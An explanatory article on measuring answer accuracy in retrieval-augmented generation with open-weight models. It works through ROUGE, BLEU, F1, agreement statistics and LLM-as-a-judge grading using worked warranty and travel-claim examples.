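# Measuring answer accuracy when open-weight language models are used in retrieval-augmented generation: ROUGE, BLEU and LLM grading

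## What it means for a RAG answer to be right

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date and will not include a company's internal files. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a chosen collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to the question, and the model then writes an answer from them. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who build such systems and found that most used them for answering questions and still checked the answers by hand. Because this is slow, developers and researchers also use automatic scores. Some, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer written in advance. Others come from a second language model that reads the answer and grades it. Whether either kind of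 score can be trusted depends on what "right" means.

### One question, step by step

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant, "What do I need to do to get a €700 travel claim paid?" The system has already split the company's documents into passages, called chunks. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions for RAG, used chunks of about 512 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Most systems also compute an embedding for each chunk, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

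When the question arrives, the search component, or retriever, compares it with the stored passages and returns the closest few, with the number set by the developer. The system then puts an instruction, the question and the retrieved passages into one prompt, and the language model, or generator, writes the answer. Itai and colleagues write this as y = G(τ, q, C), where τ is the instruction, q the question, C the retrieved passages and y the answer. Any information about this company's rules has to reach the generator through C. If C includes the sentences "Claims must reach the finance office within 30 days" and "Claims over €500 also need a manager's signature", the generator can easily write a good answer.

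### Generators that an organisation can run itself

The generator may be a commercial model that the organisation reaches over the internet, or a model it runs on its own machines. A model run in-house is generally open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Gillin (2026) notes in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that developers of these models need not release the training data or code, and that some licences restrict commercial use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires.

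Organizations often run models locally to protect their documents. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant for a Romanian government agency that administers EU rural-development funds. The assistant draws on 15,073 resolved support tickets, many containing personal data, and the agency allows none of that text to leave the premises, which ruled out every cloud model. Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues interviewed practitioners who rated the importance of data protection at 8.9 out of 10, slightly above that of answer quality (8.7), although some of them used models through commercial interfaces.

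The cost argument is more mixed. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a study of local models for preparing research data, lists the absence of per-query charges among their advantages, but running models locally requires buying hardware. In a developer survey reported by Mozilla, infrastructure and compute costs were the most common difficulty, at 27%.

Control over the model affects measurement more directly. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models as Components of Cognitive Computing architecture* (2026) points out that a cloud provider can update a model without the user's consent, which makes results hard to compare over time. A downloaded model does not change unless the user changes it, so if the score moves after a change to the retriever, an unnoticed update to the generator can't be the cause. Privacy rules also limit grading. The Romanian agency could not send answers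 to a cloud model, so Mușetoiu ran a 744-billion-parameter model overnight on a CPU to get a second opinion.

In late 2026 Chinese developers supply most of the leading open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 highest among the large ones, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Alibaba's Qwen family has the most downloads, with over 3 billion in six months against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to the Hugging Face figures that Zhang (2026) relays in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*. Downloads are only a rough guide to use. Another family from outside China is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, which Briski (2026) presents in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. The generators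 in RAG systems can be far smaller than the top-ranked models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, while the Romanian assistant ran on models of 4 and 12 billion.

Much of the research on accuracy measures used older models. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) graded answers from Flan-T5, Alpaca, Llama 2 and the closed model GPT-3.5. A buyer can learn almost nothing about Qwen3.8 from an accuracy figure for Llama 2. Findings about the measures themselves should stay useful for longer, because newer models also answer in full sentences, but this is an assumption that could fail if models start writing differently.

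### Correct, complete, faithful

An answer is correct if it gives the user the right information. Adlakha and colleagues apply this only to the part of the answer that addresses the question. If a user asks for the capital of Canada, the model has to convey that it is Ottawa, but they don't judge the correctness of anything it adds about Ottawa's population. An answer is faithful if the retrieved passages support everything in it. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Gan, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguish correctness, where the evaluator compares the answer with a sample answer, from faithfulness, where the evaluator compares it with the retrieved documents. An answer is complete if it covers all the relevant information. RAGBench, an earlier test set that Itai and colleagues summarise, scores completeness separately from faithfulness, which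 it calls adherence.

In the travel claim example, the answer "Send the claim to finance within 30 days" is faithful and true, but it leaves out the manager's signature, without which finance will send the claim back. A grader who looks only for false statements will mark it correct, but one who asks whether the employee can now get the money will not. Whether an incomplete answer counts as correct therefore depends partly on the grader's instructions, and two studies that both report "accuracy" may have scored such answers differently.

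If the answer includes the deadline and the signature and correctly adds that payment takes two weeks, it is correct and complete but not faithful, because neither retrieved sentence mentions payment times. An answer can also be faithful but wrong, for example if the retriever finds last year's handbook, with its 60-day deadline, and the generator repeats that deadline accurately.

### The retriever's error or the generator's

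Suppose the assistant gives the employee a wrong deadline of 90 days. The retriever may have returned a passage about booking flights, and the generator produced a number with no source. Or the right passage may have been in the prompt, and the generator still produced the wrong number. A score for the final answer is the same in both cases, but the two errors need different fixes.

Mușetoiu's project shows how much a RAG system's score can depend on retrieval. Better search raised the assistant's internal score from 62% to 81% without fine-tuning any model. The evaluation has only 21 questions, with 27 automatic checks in total, and some of the checks concern the kind of document the system retrieved, so the score does not measure only whether answers are right. Still, anyone who had tested an older generator before the change and a newer one after it would have credited the newer one with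 the retriever's gains.

To test the generator alone, researchers make sure that it has the right passage. In *LIT-RAGBench*, each question comes with at least eight chunks in random order, some containing the evidence and others only sharing keywords with the question. The companies, people and products are fictional so that a model cannot answer from memory. For 54 of the 114 questions, Itai and colleagues removed the evidence, so the right response is to say that the documents do not contain the answer. A refusal can therefore be right or wrong depending on what the retriever supplied. Adlakha and colleagues instead ran a real retriever but had people grade only the answers for which it had found the right passage, so they could attribute the remaining errors to the model.

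Scores from such tests are higher than the accuracy users will see. If a generator is right 90% of the time when given the right passage, and the retriever finds that passage 80% of the time, the system answers about 72% of questions correctly, plus any the generator gets right from memory or luck when the retriever misses. The tests are still useful for choosing a generator, but the 90% is not the accuracy of the whole system.

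### Reference answers

Most automatic measures of correctness compare the system's answer with a reference answer. Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, describe the usual form of the data as a question, a context and an answer. In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Switzerland?", the context is a sentence that identifies Bern as the capital, and the answer is "Bern".

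Reference answers are often only a few words long. Adlakha and colleagues give the average as 2.16 words in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 2.46 in HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia passages. In TopiOCQA, which consists of conversations, the average is about 11. Dataset builders like short answers because they are easier to write and people agree about them more readily, but users tend to prefer fuller answers, which chat models produce.

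The mismatch makes simple scoring much less reliable. One question in their study is "Where are One Direction from?", with the reference "London, England". A model that replies "One Direction are from London, England" is correct, but exact match, which requires the same words and nothing else, scores it 0. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the reference that appears in the answer (both words, so 1) and the share of the answer that appears in the reference (two words of six, so one third). A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, and here it is 0.5. GPT-3.5's actual response also mentioned Mullingar, another true origin that the retrieved text did not support, and the F1 for the whole response fell to 0.36. Token recall, the first of the two shares, is 1 for both responses.

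### Reading the agreement figures

Studies that check a measure usually collect human verdicts and report how well the measure agrees with them. A handful of statistics recur.

Pearson correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If people mark four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, a metric that scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has r = 1. If the metric gives the last answer 0.9 instead, r drops to 0.90. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it is 1 in both cases. Its two common versions are Spearman's and Kendall's. If the metric swaps the best two answers, Spearman's is 0.8. Kendall's is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, because five of the six pairs of answers are in the right order and one is reversed.

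None of these is sensitive to the level of the scores. Suppose a metric gives three systems 20%, 30% and 40%, while people find 60%, 70% and 80% of their answers right. The metric correlates perfectly with human judgment but understates each system's accuracy by 40 points.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance on verdicts such as right and wrong: κ = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance), where "observed" is the share of cases on which they agree and "chance" is the share expected if they marked at random. Suppose two people each mark 80 of the same 100 answers correct. If they chose those 80 at random, they would still agree on 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.5. A grader who passes every answer agrees with either of them 80% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

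Correcting for chance agreement matters because in many test sets most answers are right. In the study by Adlakha and colleagues, two people marked each answer and agreed on 92.42% of them, but Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's that allows for more raters, was 0.764. Kappa was lower mainly because about four answers in five were correct. Even with the question and the reference in front of them, the two people disagreed on roughly one answer in thirteen, and a third person settled those. An automatic measure that disagrees with the final verdict at about that rate may be doing no worse than a person.

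All these statistics can be computed on individual answers or on the average scores of whole systems, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about a metric. For example, a metric might wrongly reject 30% of every system's right answers and never accept a wrong one. If system A gets 70 of 100 answers right and system B gets 60, they score 49 and 42. The metric ranks them correctly, though it misjudges 39 of the 200 answers.

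A metric can be right about single answers nearly all the time and still pick the wrong system if it marks down long answers. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions. System A is terse, gets 70 right and scores 70. System B is wordy and gets 80 right, but the metric marks 20 of those wrong because of their length, so B scores 60. Over the 200 answers, the metric agrees with people 90% of the time, and its kappa is 0.76, as good as that of the human markers above. This is a risk when comparing open-weight models, because models from different developers differ in how much they write. A good system-level correlation is some reassurance, but it often rests on very few systems. With three systems, a metric that ranked at random would match the human order one time in six.

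## How ROUGE and BLEU score an answer

BLEU and ROUGE are older than retrieval-augmented generation and were built for other tasks. Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2002 to score machine translations. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) presented a family of scores for machine-written summaries. People had been marking both kinds of text by hand, which was slow. Lin notes that even a simple manual evaluation for one summarization contest, the Document Understanding Conference, would take more than 3,000 hours. Both metrics instead count the words that a text shares with one written by a person.

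The early evidence for both metrics came from the average scores of whole systems. Lin compared each system's average ROUGE score with the average mark from human judges, for between 6 and 18 systems per task. On 100-word summaries of single documents from 2002, the ROUGE variants in common use today correlated with the judges at 0.98 or 0.99, but the correlations were often much lower for summaries of several documents. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists BLEU's original validation as system-level too. Those results don't show how well either metric scores a single answer. Lin's judges also marked coverage, meaning how much of a human summary's content the machine's summary contained, rather than whether the machine's summary was true.

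Length caused less trouble in translation and summarization than it does in RAG. A translation is usually about as long as its reference, because both express the same sentence, and the summarization tasks had target lengths of 10 to 400 words. A RAG system can write a paragraph in reply to a question whose reference answer is two words long.

Researchers still use both metrics for this purpose. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) reports that LongEval, an evaluation campaign for search systems, uses ROUGE-L and BERTScore as the two primary measures for its RAG task. BERTScore matches words by their embeddings instead of their spelling. *MemPrivacy* (2026), which tests a memory system for AI agents, gives BLEU-1, BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L scores.

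### BLEU

Suppose a customer asks how long a product's warranty lasts, and the reference answer is "the warranty lasts two years". One system replies "the warranty lasts three years", which is wrong. Another replies "According to the documents provided, the warranty lasts two years from the date of purchase", which is right.

BLEU compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For example, "warranty" is a 1-gram and "the warranty" is a 2-gram, or bigram. The calculation has three steps.

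1. For each n from 1 up to a chosen maximum N, count the n-grams in the answer that also occur in the reference, and divide by the number of n-grams in the answer. The result is the precision pₙ. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. Papineni and colleagues illustrated the need for it with an output consisting of the word "the" seven times. If the reference contains "the" twice, p₁ is 2/7, where a plain count would give 7/7.
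2. Take the geometric mean of the precisions: multiply them together and take the Nth root.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP. It is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the answer.

The formula is therefore

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BLEU includes a brevity penalty because precision alone favours very short answers. The answer "two", for example, has a p₁ of 1. Answers that are too long need no separate penalty, since every extra word already lowers the precisions.

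For the wrong warranty answer, four of the five words match, so p₁ is 4/5. Two of its four bigrams match ("the warranty" and "warranty lasts"), so p₂ is 2/4. The answer is as long as the reference, so BP is 1 and BLEU-2 is √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. The right answer has 15 words. It contains "the" three times, but clipping allows only one match, so p₁ is 5/15. Four of its 14 bigrams match, so BLEU-2 is √(5/15 × 4/14) = 0.31, about half the wrong answer's score.

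BLEU-4, the usual version in translation research, reverses the order. Both 4-grams in the wrong answer contain "three", so p₄ is 0, and a geometric mean with a zero in it is 0. The right answer has precisions of 5/15, 4/14, 3/13 and 2/12, which give a score of 0.25.

This advantage of BLEU-4 depends on the reference being short. If the reference is "the warranty on this product lasts two years" and both answers include the extra words, three of the wrong answer's five 4-grams do not contain the wrong word. The wrong answer gets 0.71 and the right one 0.39. A single wrong word in a long sentence lowers any n-gram score only a little, even if it is the only word the customer cares about.

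### ROUGE

ROUGE stands for recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation. Its simplest form, ROUGE-N, has the same numerator as BLEU's pₙ but a different denominator:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE recall is the share of the reference that appears in the answer. On the warranty question, the wrong answer scores 4/5 on ROUGE-1 and 2/4 on ROUGE-2, while the long right answer scores 1 on both. Adding words to an answer can't lower its recall.

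ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. The LCS is three words for the first candidate ("police the gunman") and two for the second ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-L scores the first, which has the right meaning, 0.75 and the second 0.50.

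With m words in the reference and n in the answer, Lin defines ROUGE-L as follows:

R = LCS/m, P = LCS/n, F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

R is recall, P is precision and β sets how much recall counts. With β = 1 the formula gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which *MemPrivacy* and LongEval both use. If β is very large, F nearly equals R, and Lin reports that the summarization contests used β this way.

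For the wrong warranty answer, the longest common subsequence (LCS) with the reference is four words ("the warranty lasts years"), and precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. For the long right answer, the LCS is all five reference words, so recall is 1, but precision is 5/15 and F1 is 0.50. The right answer therefore scores higher than the wrong one on recall but lower on F1.

Papers do not all define ROUGE-1 the same way. *RAG-BioQA* (2025), which tests a system that answers biomedical questions, defines it as recall, whereas many current tools report F1. Readers have to check the formula to know whether long answers lose points.

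Lin's package has two more variants. ROUGE-W gives extra credit for consecutive matches. ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that appear in the same order in both texts, however far apart they are. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the text's length, ROUGE-S F1 penalizes long answers even more. The wrong warranty answer gets 0.60 and the long correct one gets 0.17.

When an answer has several sentences, its ROUGE-L score can depend on whether the program compares the texts whole or sentence by sentence. Suppose the reference says "send the claim within 30 days" and then "get a manager to sign it", and the system gives the same two sentences in the other order. If the program treats each text as one sequence, the LCS is 6 words of 12 and ROUGE-L is 0.50. Lin's method for longer texts compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the answer and combines the matches,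 which gives 1. The software library TorchMetrics reports both versions and calls the sentence-by-sentence one rougeLsum.

### Exact match, F1 and token recall

Researchers developed simpler scores for question answering, where reference answers are short. *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions about text passages, popularised two, exact match and F1. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 also ignores word order and, apart from leaving out the articles, is the same as ROUGE-1 with β = 1.

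Even people score well below 100% on exact match. SQuAD's development and test sets have at least three human answers to each question, and scoring one person's answer against the others gave 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. The answers differed mostly because people included different inessential words. For example, one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another wrote "movement of the monsoon trough", which gives an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.67. People tested on another dataset, *Quasar* (2017), lost points for entering "0" where the reference had "zero".

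Adlakha and colleagues proposed token recall, the recall component of F1, for chat models. A stricter version counts an answer as correct only if it contains the whole reference as an unbroken string. Strict recall grades both answers to the warranty question correctly, since "the warranty lasts two years" occurs word for word in the long answer and not in the wrong one. But it also accepts "It is not true that the warranty lasts two years" and rejects any paraphrase.

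Other correct answers can share few words with the reference. "You are covered for 24 months" has no word in common with it, and "Two years" leaves out most of it. In the table, the F1 and token recall scores exclude articles, as in SQuAD, while the ROUGE-L and BLEU scores include them.

| Answer | Right? | Exact match | F1 | Token recall | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
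| the warranty lasts three years | No | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| According to the documents provided, the warranty lasts two years from the date of purchase | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| you are covered for 24 months | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| two years | Yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.22 | undefined |

No column ranks all three right answers above the wrong one. Token recall handles the long answer well but ranks "two years" below "the warranty lasts three years", because the wrong answer repeats more of the reference's wording. BLEU-4 is undefined for "two years" because a two-word answer contains no 3-grams or 4-grams, and programs handle this case differently.

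### The ceiling that length sets

The long right answer got an F1 of 0.50 even though it contained every word of the reference. In general, if an answer of n words shares k words with a reference of r words, precision is k/n and recall is k/r. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2k / (r + n)

If the reference has r words and the answer has n, they can share at most r words, so F1 is at most 2r/(r + n). The same limit applies to the F1 form of ROUGE-L, because the longest common subsequence can't be longer than the reference.

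For a two-word reference, the typical length in Natural Questions, a right answer of 25 words gets at most 4/27, or 0.15. A wrong answer can easily beat that. If the reference is "London, England", the reply "Manchester, England" has an F1 of 0.50. These are the highest possible scores for right answers of three lengths:

| Reference length | 15-word answer | 25-word answer | 100-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
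| 2 words | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 5 words | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 11 words | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Some researchers count an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.5. Under this rule, an answer more than three times as long as the reference always fails. For a two-word reference the limit is six words, the length of "One Direction are from London, England".

BLEU's maximum scores are even lower. With the same two-word reference and 25-word answer, p₁ is at most 2/25 and p₂ at most 1/24, so BLEU-2 can't exceed 0.06. BLEU-4 without correction is always 0, because a two-word reference has no 4-grams to match.

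Because of the ceiling, a wordy generator can score far below a terse one even when both answer every question correctly. If every reference is two words long, a model that always writes 10 words can reach an F1 of at most 0.33, and one that always writes 40 words can reach at most 0.10. Telling both models to be brief may not even out the lengths. *RECOM* (2026), a test of automatic metrics on questions from Reddit, limited every model to 50 words and still found that answer length varied substantially between models.

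Token recall and the recall form of ROUGE have no such ceiling, but they don't penalize extra text. A generator that copied every retrieved passage into its answer would get a token recall of 1 whenever the retriever had found a passage containing the reference's words. Recall works as a measure of correctness only if models don't pad their answers like this or hedge by listing several possibilities.

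### Several reference answers

One remedy for paraphrase is to write more references. If "24 months" is added as a second reference for the warranty question, the F1 of the answer "you are covered for 24 months" rises from 0 to 0.50. The answer contains both words of the new reference, but its four other words keep the score from going higher.

Methods for combining references differ. *SQuAD* takes the highest F1 over all the references for a question. Lin describes three procedures for ROUGE, which give different results here. The general formula adds up the n-grams of all references, so the answer matches 2 of 7 words, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.29. Lin recommends scoring the answer against each reference separately and keeping the best result, which is 1. The ROUGE software uses jackknifing, which leaves out one reference at a time, takes the best score among those that remain, and averages the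 results. With two references, this is the average of the two scores, 0.50. Lin used jackknifing to make human and machine scores comparable, since a person's summary can be scored only against the other people's. TorchMetrics, by contrast, keeps the best score by default, according to its *ROUGE Score* documentation.

BLEU counts a word or n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of the references, and its brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the answer. A wrong answer can therefore score well by combining words from different references. With the references "the warranty lasts two years" and "24 months", the answer "the warranty lasts 24 years" has a BLEU-1 of 1, because each of its words occurs in one of the references and it is as long as the first one.

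More references generally mean higher scores. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's English–Finnish translations at 22.04 on BLEU's 0–100 scale with one reference and 25.25 with two. Scores from two test sets are therefore not comparable if one has more references per question.

### Settings that change the score

Before counting words, a program has to split the text into them, a step called tokenization. A program that splits only at spaces treats "years." with a full stop as a different word from "years". The right answer "the warranty lasts two years." then gets 0.80 on ROUGE-L, the same as the wrong answer without a full stop.

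Programs may also apply stemming, which cuts words down to a common root so that "year" matches "years". Scored against the original five-word reference, the correct answer "a two-year warranty" gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.25 if the program keeps "two-year" as one word, 0.44 if it splits at the hyphen, and 0.67 if it also applies stemming. Lin found that stemming made no difference to the correlations with human judges on single-document summaries, but those correlations used each system's average score. TorchMetrics leaves stemming off by default.

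For BLEU, the largest choice is how to handle zeros. Papineni and colleagues designed it for a whole test set, or corpus. They add up the matches and the n-grams over all sentences before dividing. Zero counts are rare at that scale but common for a single sentence, and *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* (2020) warns that sentence scores are very often 0 for this reason. The two warranty answers have BLEU-4 scores of 0 and 0.25, which average 0.12. Pooling their counts as a corpus of two gives a BLEU-4 score of 0.27.

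Smoothing avoids the zeros by giving a little credit for missing n-grams. SacreBLEU, Post's standard program for computing BLEU, uses exponential smoothing, which counts the missing 4-gram in the wrong warranty answer as half a match. This raises the answer's BLEU-4 from 0 to 0.43, while the long right answer stays at 0.25. Another common method adds one to the counts for bigrams and longer n-grams, which gives the wrong answer 0.53 and the right one 0.29. Both methods rank the wrong answer above the right one, whereas BLEU-4 without smoothing ranks them correctly.

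Post measured how much tokenization alone changes BLEU scores in translation. He scored a single system's output in 12 language directions, using several common ways of splitting the text. The differences averaged about 1 point out of 100 and reached 1.8, more than many of the improvements that papers report. Ignoring capital letters added another 1.2 points for German to English. When he replaced rare words with a single placeholder in both the output and the reference, an easy mistake to make, the English–Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. He also checked seven well-cited papers and could not determine which settings four of them had used, including the paper that introduced the transformer.

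His remedy was SacreBLEU, which does its own tokenization and prints a short line recording the settings, so that readers can check whether two scores are comparable. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that authors were still copying BLEU scores from earlier work without knowing how the text had been processed, and often left out SacreBLEU's line of settings. Even two scores from the same program based on SacreBLEU may not be comparable, because the settings can differ. TorchMetrics' *sacre bleu score*, for example, has five tokenization options and lets users turn smoothing and lowercasing on or off, which makes 20 possible settings.

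ROUGE-L scores of 0.42 in one paper and 0.38 in another are no evidence that the first model is better. The safe way to compare the models is to score their answers to the same questions with one program, using saved answers if the earlier researchers published them. This removes the differences between implementations but leaves the length ceiling, which is part of the formula.

### How often the problem cases occur

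The formulas for ROUGE and BLEU make these errors possible. The warranty answers are invented examples, so they don't show whether such errors are common enough to distort a comparison of real systems.

That depends partly on what the wrong answers look like. Suppose every reference is two words long, every right answer is 25 words long and contains both, and every wrong answer shares no word with the reference. Right answers then score 0.15 and wrong ones 0. These scores are low, but a threshold of 0.1 would separate right from wrong without error. If the wrong answers tend to be near misses, with a different number or year in an otherwise identical sentence, many of them will score above the right ones. A test set about dates, prices and deadlines, which are common subjects in company documents, probably produces more near misses than one about people and places.

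It also depends on how often right answers use different words from the reference, how much the models differ in length, and how many points an answer gets for words that almost any answer would contain. Such words can earn many points. In *RECOM*, answers shuffled so that they were paired with the wrong questions still had a BLEU-1 of 16.56%, against 21% to 23% for correctly paired answers. None of these quantities can be worked out from the formulas. Measuring them requires having people mark answers that models actually wrote and comparing the marks with the scores.

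## How a language model grades an answer

The answer "You are covered for 24 months" shares no words with the reference "the warranty lasts two years", so every overlap metric gives it 0, although most customers would accept it. A language model can usually tell that the two sentences mean the same thing, so many researchers now use one model, the LLM grader, to mark the answers of another. They often call this method "LLM-as-a-judge".

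### From prompt to graded accuracy

Grading a test set takes four steps.

1. A program fills in a prompt with the question, the reference answer and the system's answer.
2. The same prompt contains a rubric, which defines each possible verdict, and usually an instruction to return only a label such as "A" or "B".
3. The grader writes a reply, and the program searches it for the label.
4. The program turns the verdicts into numbers and averages them. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is the graded accuracy, the share of answers that the grader marked correct.

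Itai and colleagues write the verdict as J(q, a, y), where q is the question, a the reference answer and y the system's answer. J is 1 if y is consistent with a and 0 otherwise. For n questions,

Accuracy = (1/n) × Σ J(qᵢ, aᵢ, yᵢ)

They calculate this for each of five question categories and average the five results, so a question in a small category counts for more than one in a large category. Their grader was GPT-4.1. They consider this kind of marking relatively easy to automate because the grader only has to compare two texts. It doesn't need to know a company's travel rules, since the reference answer contains them. Graders sometimes mark from their own knowledge anyway.

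Even a simple comparison requires decisions, such as whether to accept a different unit. One question asked for a data capacity in GB, and the reference answer was "0.5 GB". Models answered "500 MB", the figure in the source document, and got no credit. A rubric that accepted equivalent quantities in other units would have marked them correct.

### Right, wrong or not attempted

A right/wrong scale scores a refusal the same as an invented answer. The employee with the €700 claim can ask a colleague if the model refuses, but may lose the money if it gives a wrong deadline. Itai and colleagues therefore also counted how often models refused questions that the passages answered. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 25.9% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 21.3% and Qwen3-235B-Instruct 8.3%.

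Some researchers use a third verdict, "not attempted". OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models answer without retrieval, popularised this scale. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a corrected version of the set, combine the verdicts into a single score. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They call it F1, but it has nothing to do with shared words. With N questions, c right answers and w wrong ones, it simplifies to

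2c / (N + c + w)

Suppose system A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while system B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and declines to answer 30. A has the higher plain accuracy, 60% to 55%, but B has the higher combined score, 0.65 to 0.60. The combined score still rewards some guessing, because one more attempt raises it on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. B would therefore gain on average from any guess with a better than 32% chance of being right.

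In RAG, whether a "not attempted" is a fault depends on whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. Itai and colleagues knew which questions had no answer in the passages, but with a real retriever someone has to check.

### Partial credit

An answer that gives the 30-day deadline but omits the manager's signature is only partly right. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had people mark RAG answers 1 if they fully addressed the question, 0.5 if they covered part of it, and 0 if they failed or contradicted the reference. This answer would get 0.5. The drawback is that the average is no longer the share of right answers. A system that half-answers every question scores the same as one that gets half of them completely right and the rest wrong.

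Some scales are finer. Muhamed (2025), in *CCRS*, a set of five RAG metrics, asks the grader for a number from 0 to 100. His correctness score also includes exact match:

0.7 × exact match + 0.3 × (grader's mark / 100)

None of the correct answers to the warranty question matches the reference exactly, so none can score above 0.3 on this formula, even if the grader gives it full marks. Most of the score depends on wording, a weakness that an LLM grader should remove.

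### How the rubric changes the verdict

Two grading prompts can use the same three labels (correct, incorrect and non-attempt) and still lead to different verdicts. Suppose the system answers "The warranty lasts two years and covers accidental damage", but the warranty doesn't cover accidental damage. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it "matches, implies or covers the correct answer", so this one probably passes. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts any answer that adds a false claim as incorrect. A vague answer such as "The warranty is fairly long" is a non-attempt under the *Cortex* prompt, but the other prompt reserves that label for empty answers and abstentions.

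The original SimpleQA prompt, printed in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), gives examples of how to grade many such cases. Misspelled names pass if they clearly refer to the same person. Numbers must be right to the last significant figure of the reference, so if the reference is 120k, then 115k and 124k pass but 113k fails.

Haas and colleagues looked for ambiguities in this prompt by having the grader mark each answer ten times at a high temperature, which makes its output more random. They then read the answers on which its verdicts differed most. Some were correct but contained extra information, as chat models' answers often do. Others hedged or gave an approximate number, such as 180 where the reference was 200. The researchers then replaced the rule about significant figures with a range of accepted values for each number. For example, the longitude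 of Lilongwe could be anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4%.

That is a gain of 1.9 points without any improvement in the model, and it is as large as many differences between competing systems. There is no standard grading prompt, and Brehme and colleagues cite this in their literature review as a reason results from different studies are hard to compare.

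### Answer Accuracy in the Ragas library

Ragas, a widely used software library for evaluating RAG systems, offers a ready-made metric called Answer Accuracy. According to Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, it sends the grader two separate prompts. Each prompt asks for a mark of 4 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 2 if it matches partly, and 0 if it is inaccurate or answers a different question. In the second prompt, the system's answer and the reference trade places. If S₁ and S₂ are the two marks,

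Answer Accuracy = (S₁/4 + S₂/4) / 2

The possible results are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If only one reply contains a valid mark, the metric uses that mark. Han and colleagues say that swapping the two texts protects against position bias, the tendency of a grader to favour a text because of its position in the prompt.

The software library PyTorch Geometric includes an adaptation of the method, and its *Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge* gives the full wording of both prompts. To score a 4 under the first prompt, the user's answer must be fully contained in the reference and equivalent to it in all terms, numbers, dates and units. The second prompt puts the system's answer under the label "Reference Answer" and the real reference under "User Answer". With the labels swapped, the grader checks whether the reference covers everything in the system's answer, so a correct extra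 detail can lower the score.

The code that reads the marks looks for the digit 4 anywhere in the reply, then for 3, 2, 1 and 0, and takes the first it finds. If a grader ignores the instruction to return only a number and writes "0 out of 4", the answer gets full marks. Anyone using such a program should read a sample of the raw replies.

### Checking claim by claim

The alternative is to break the answers into separate statements, or claims, and check them one at a time. In *RagChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had the open-weight model Llama 3 70B split both the system's answer and the reference into claims. The same model then checked whether the reference supported each of the system's claims, and whether the system's answer supported each of the reference's. The results are

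claim precision = supported claims in the system's answer / all claims in the system's answer

claim recall = supported claims in the reference / all claims in the reference

Claim F1 is their harmonic mean.

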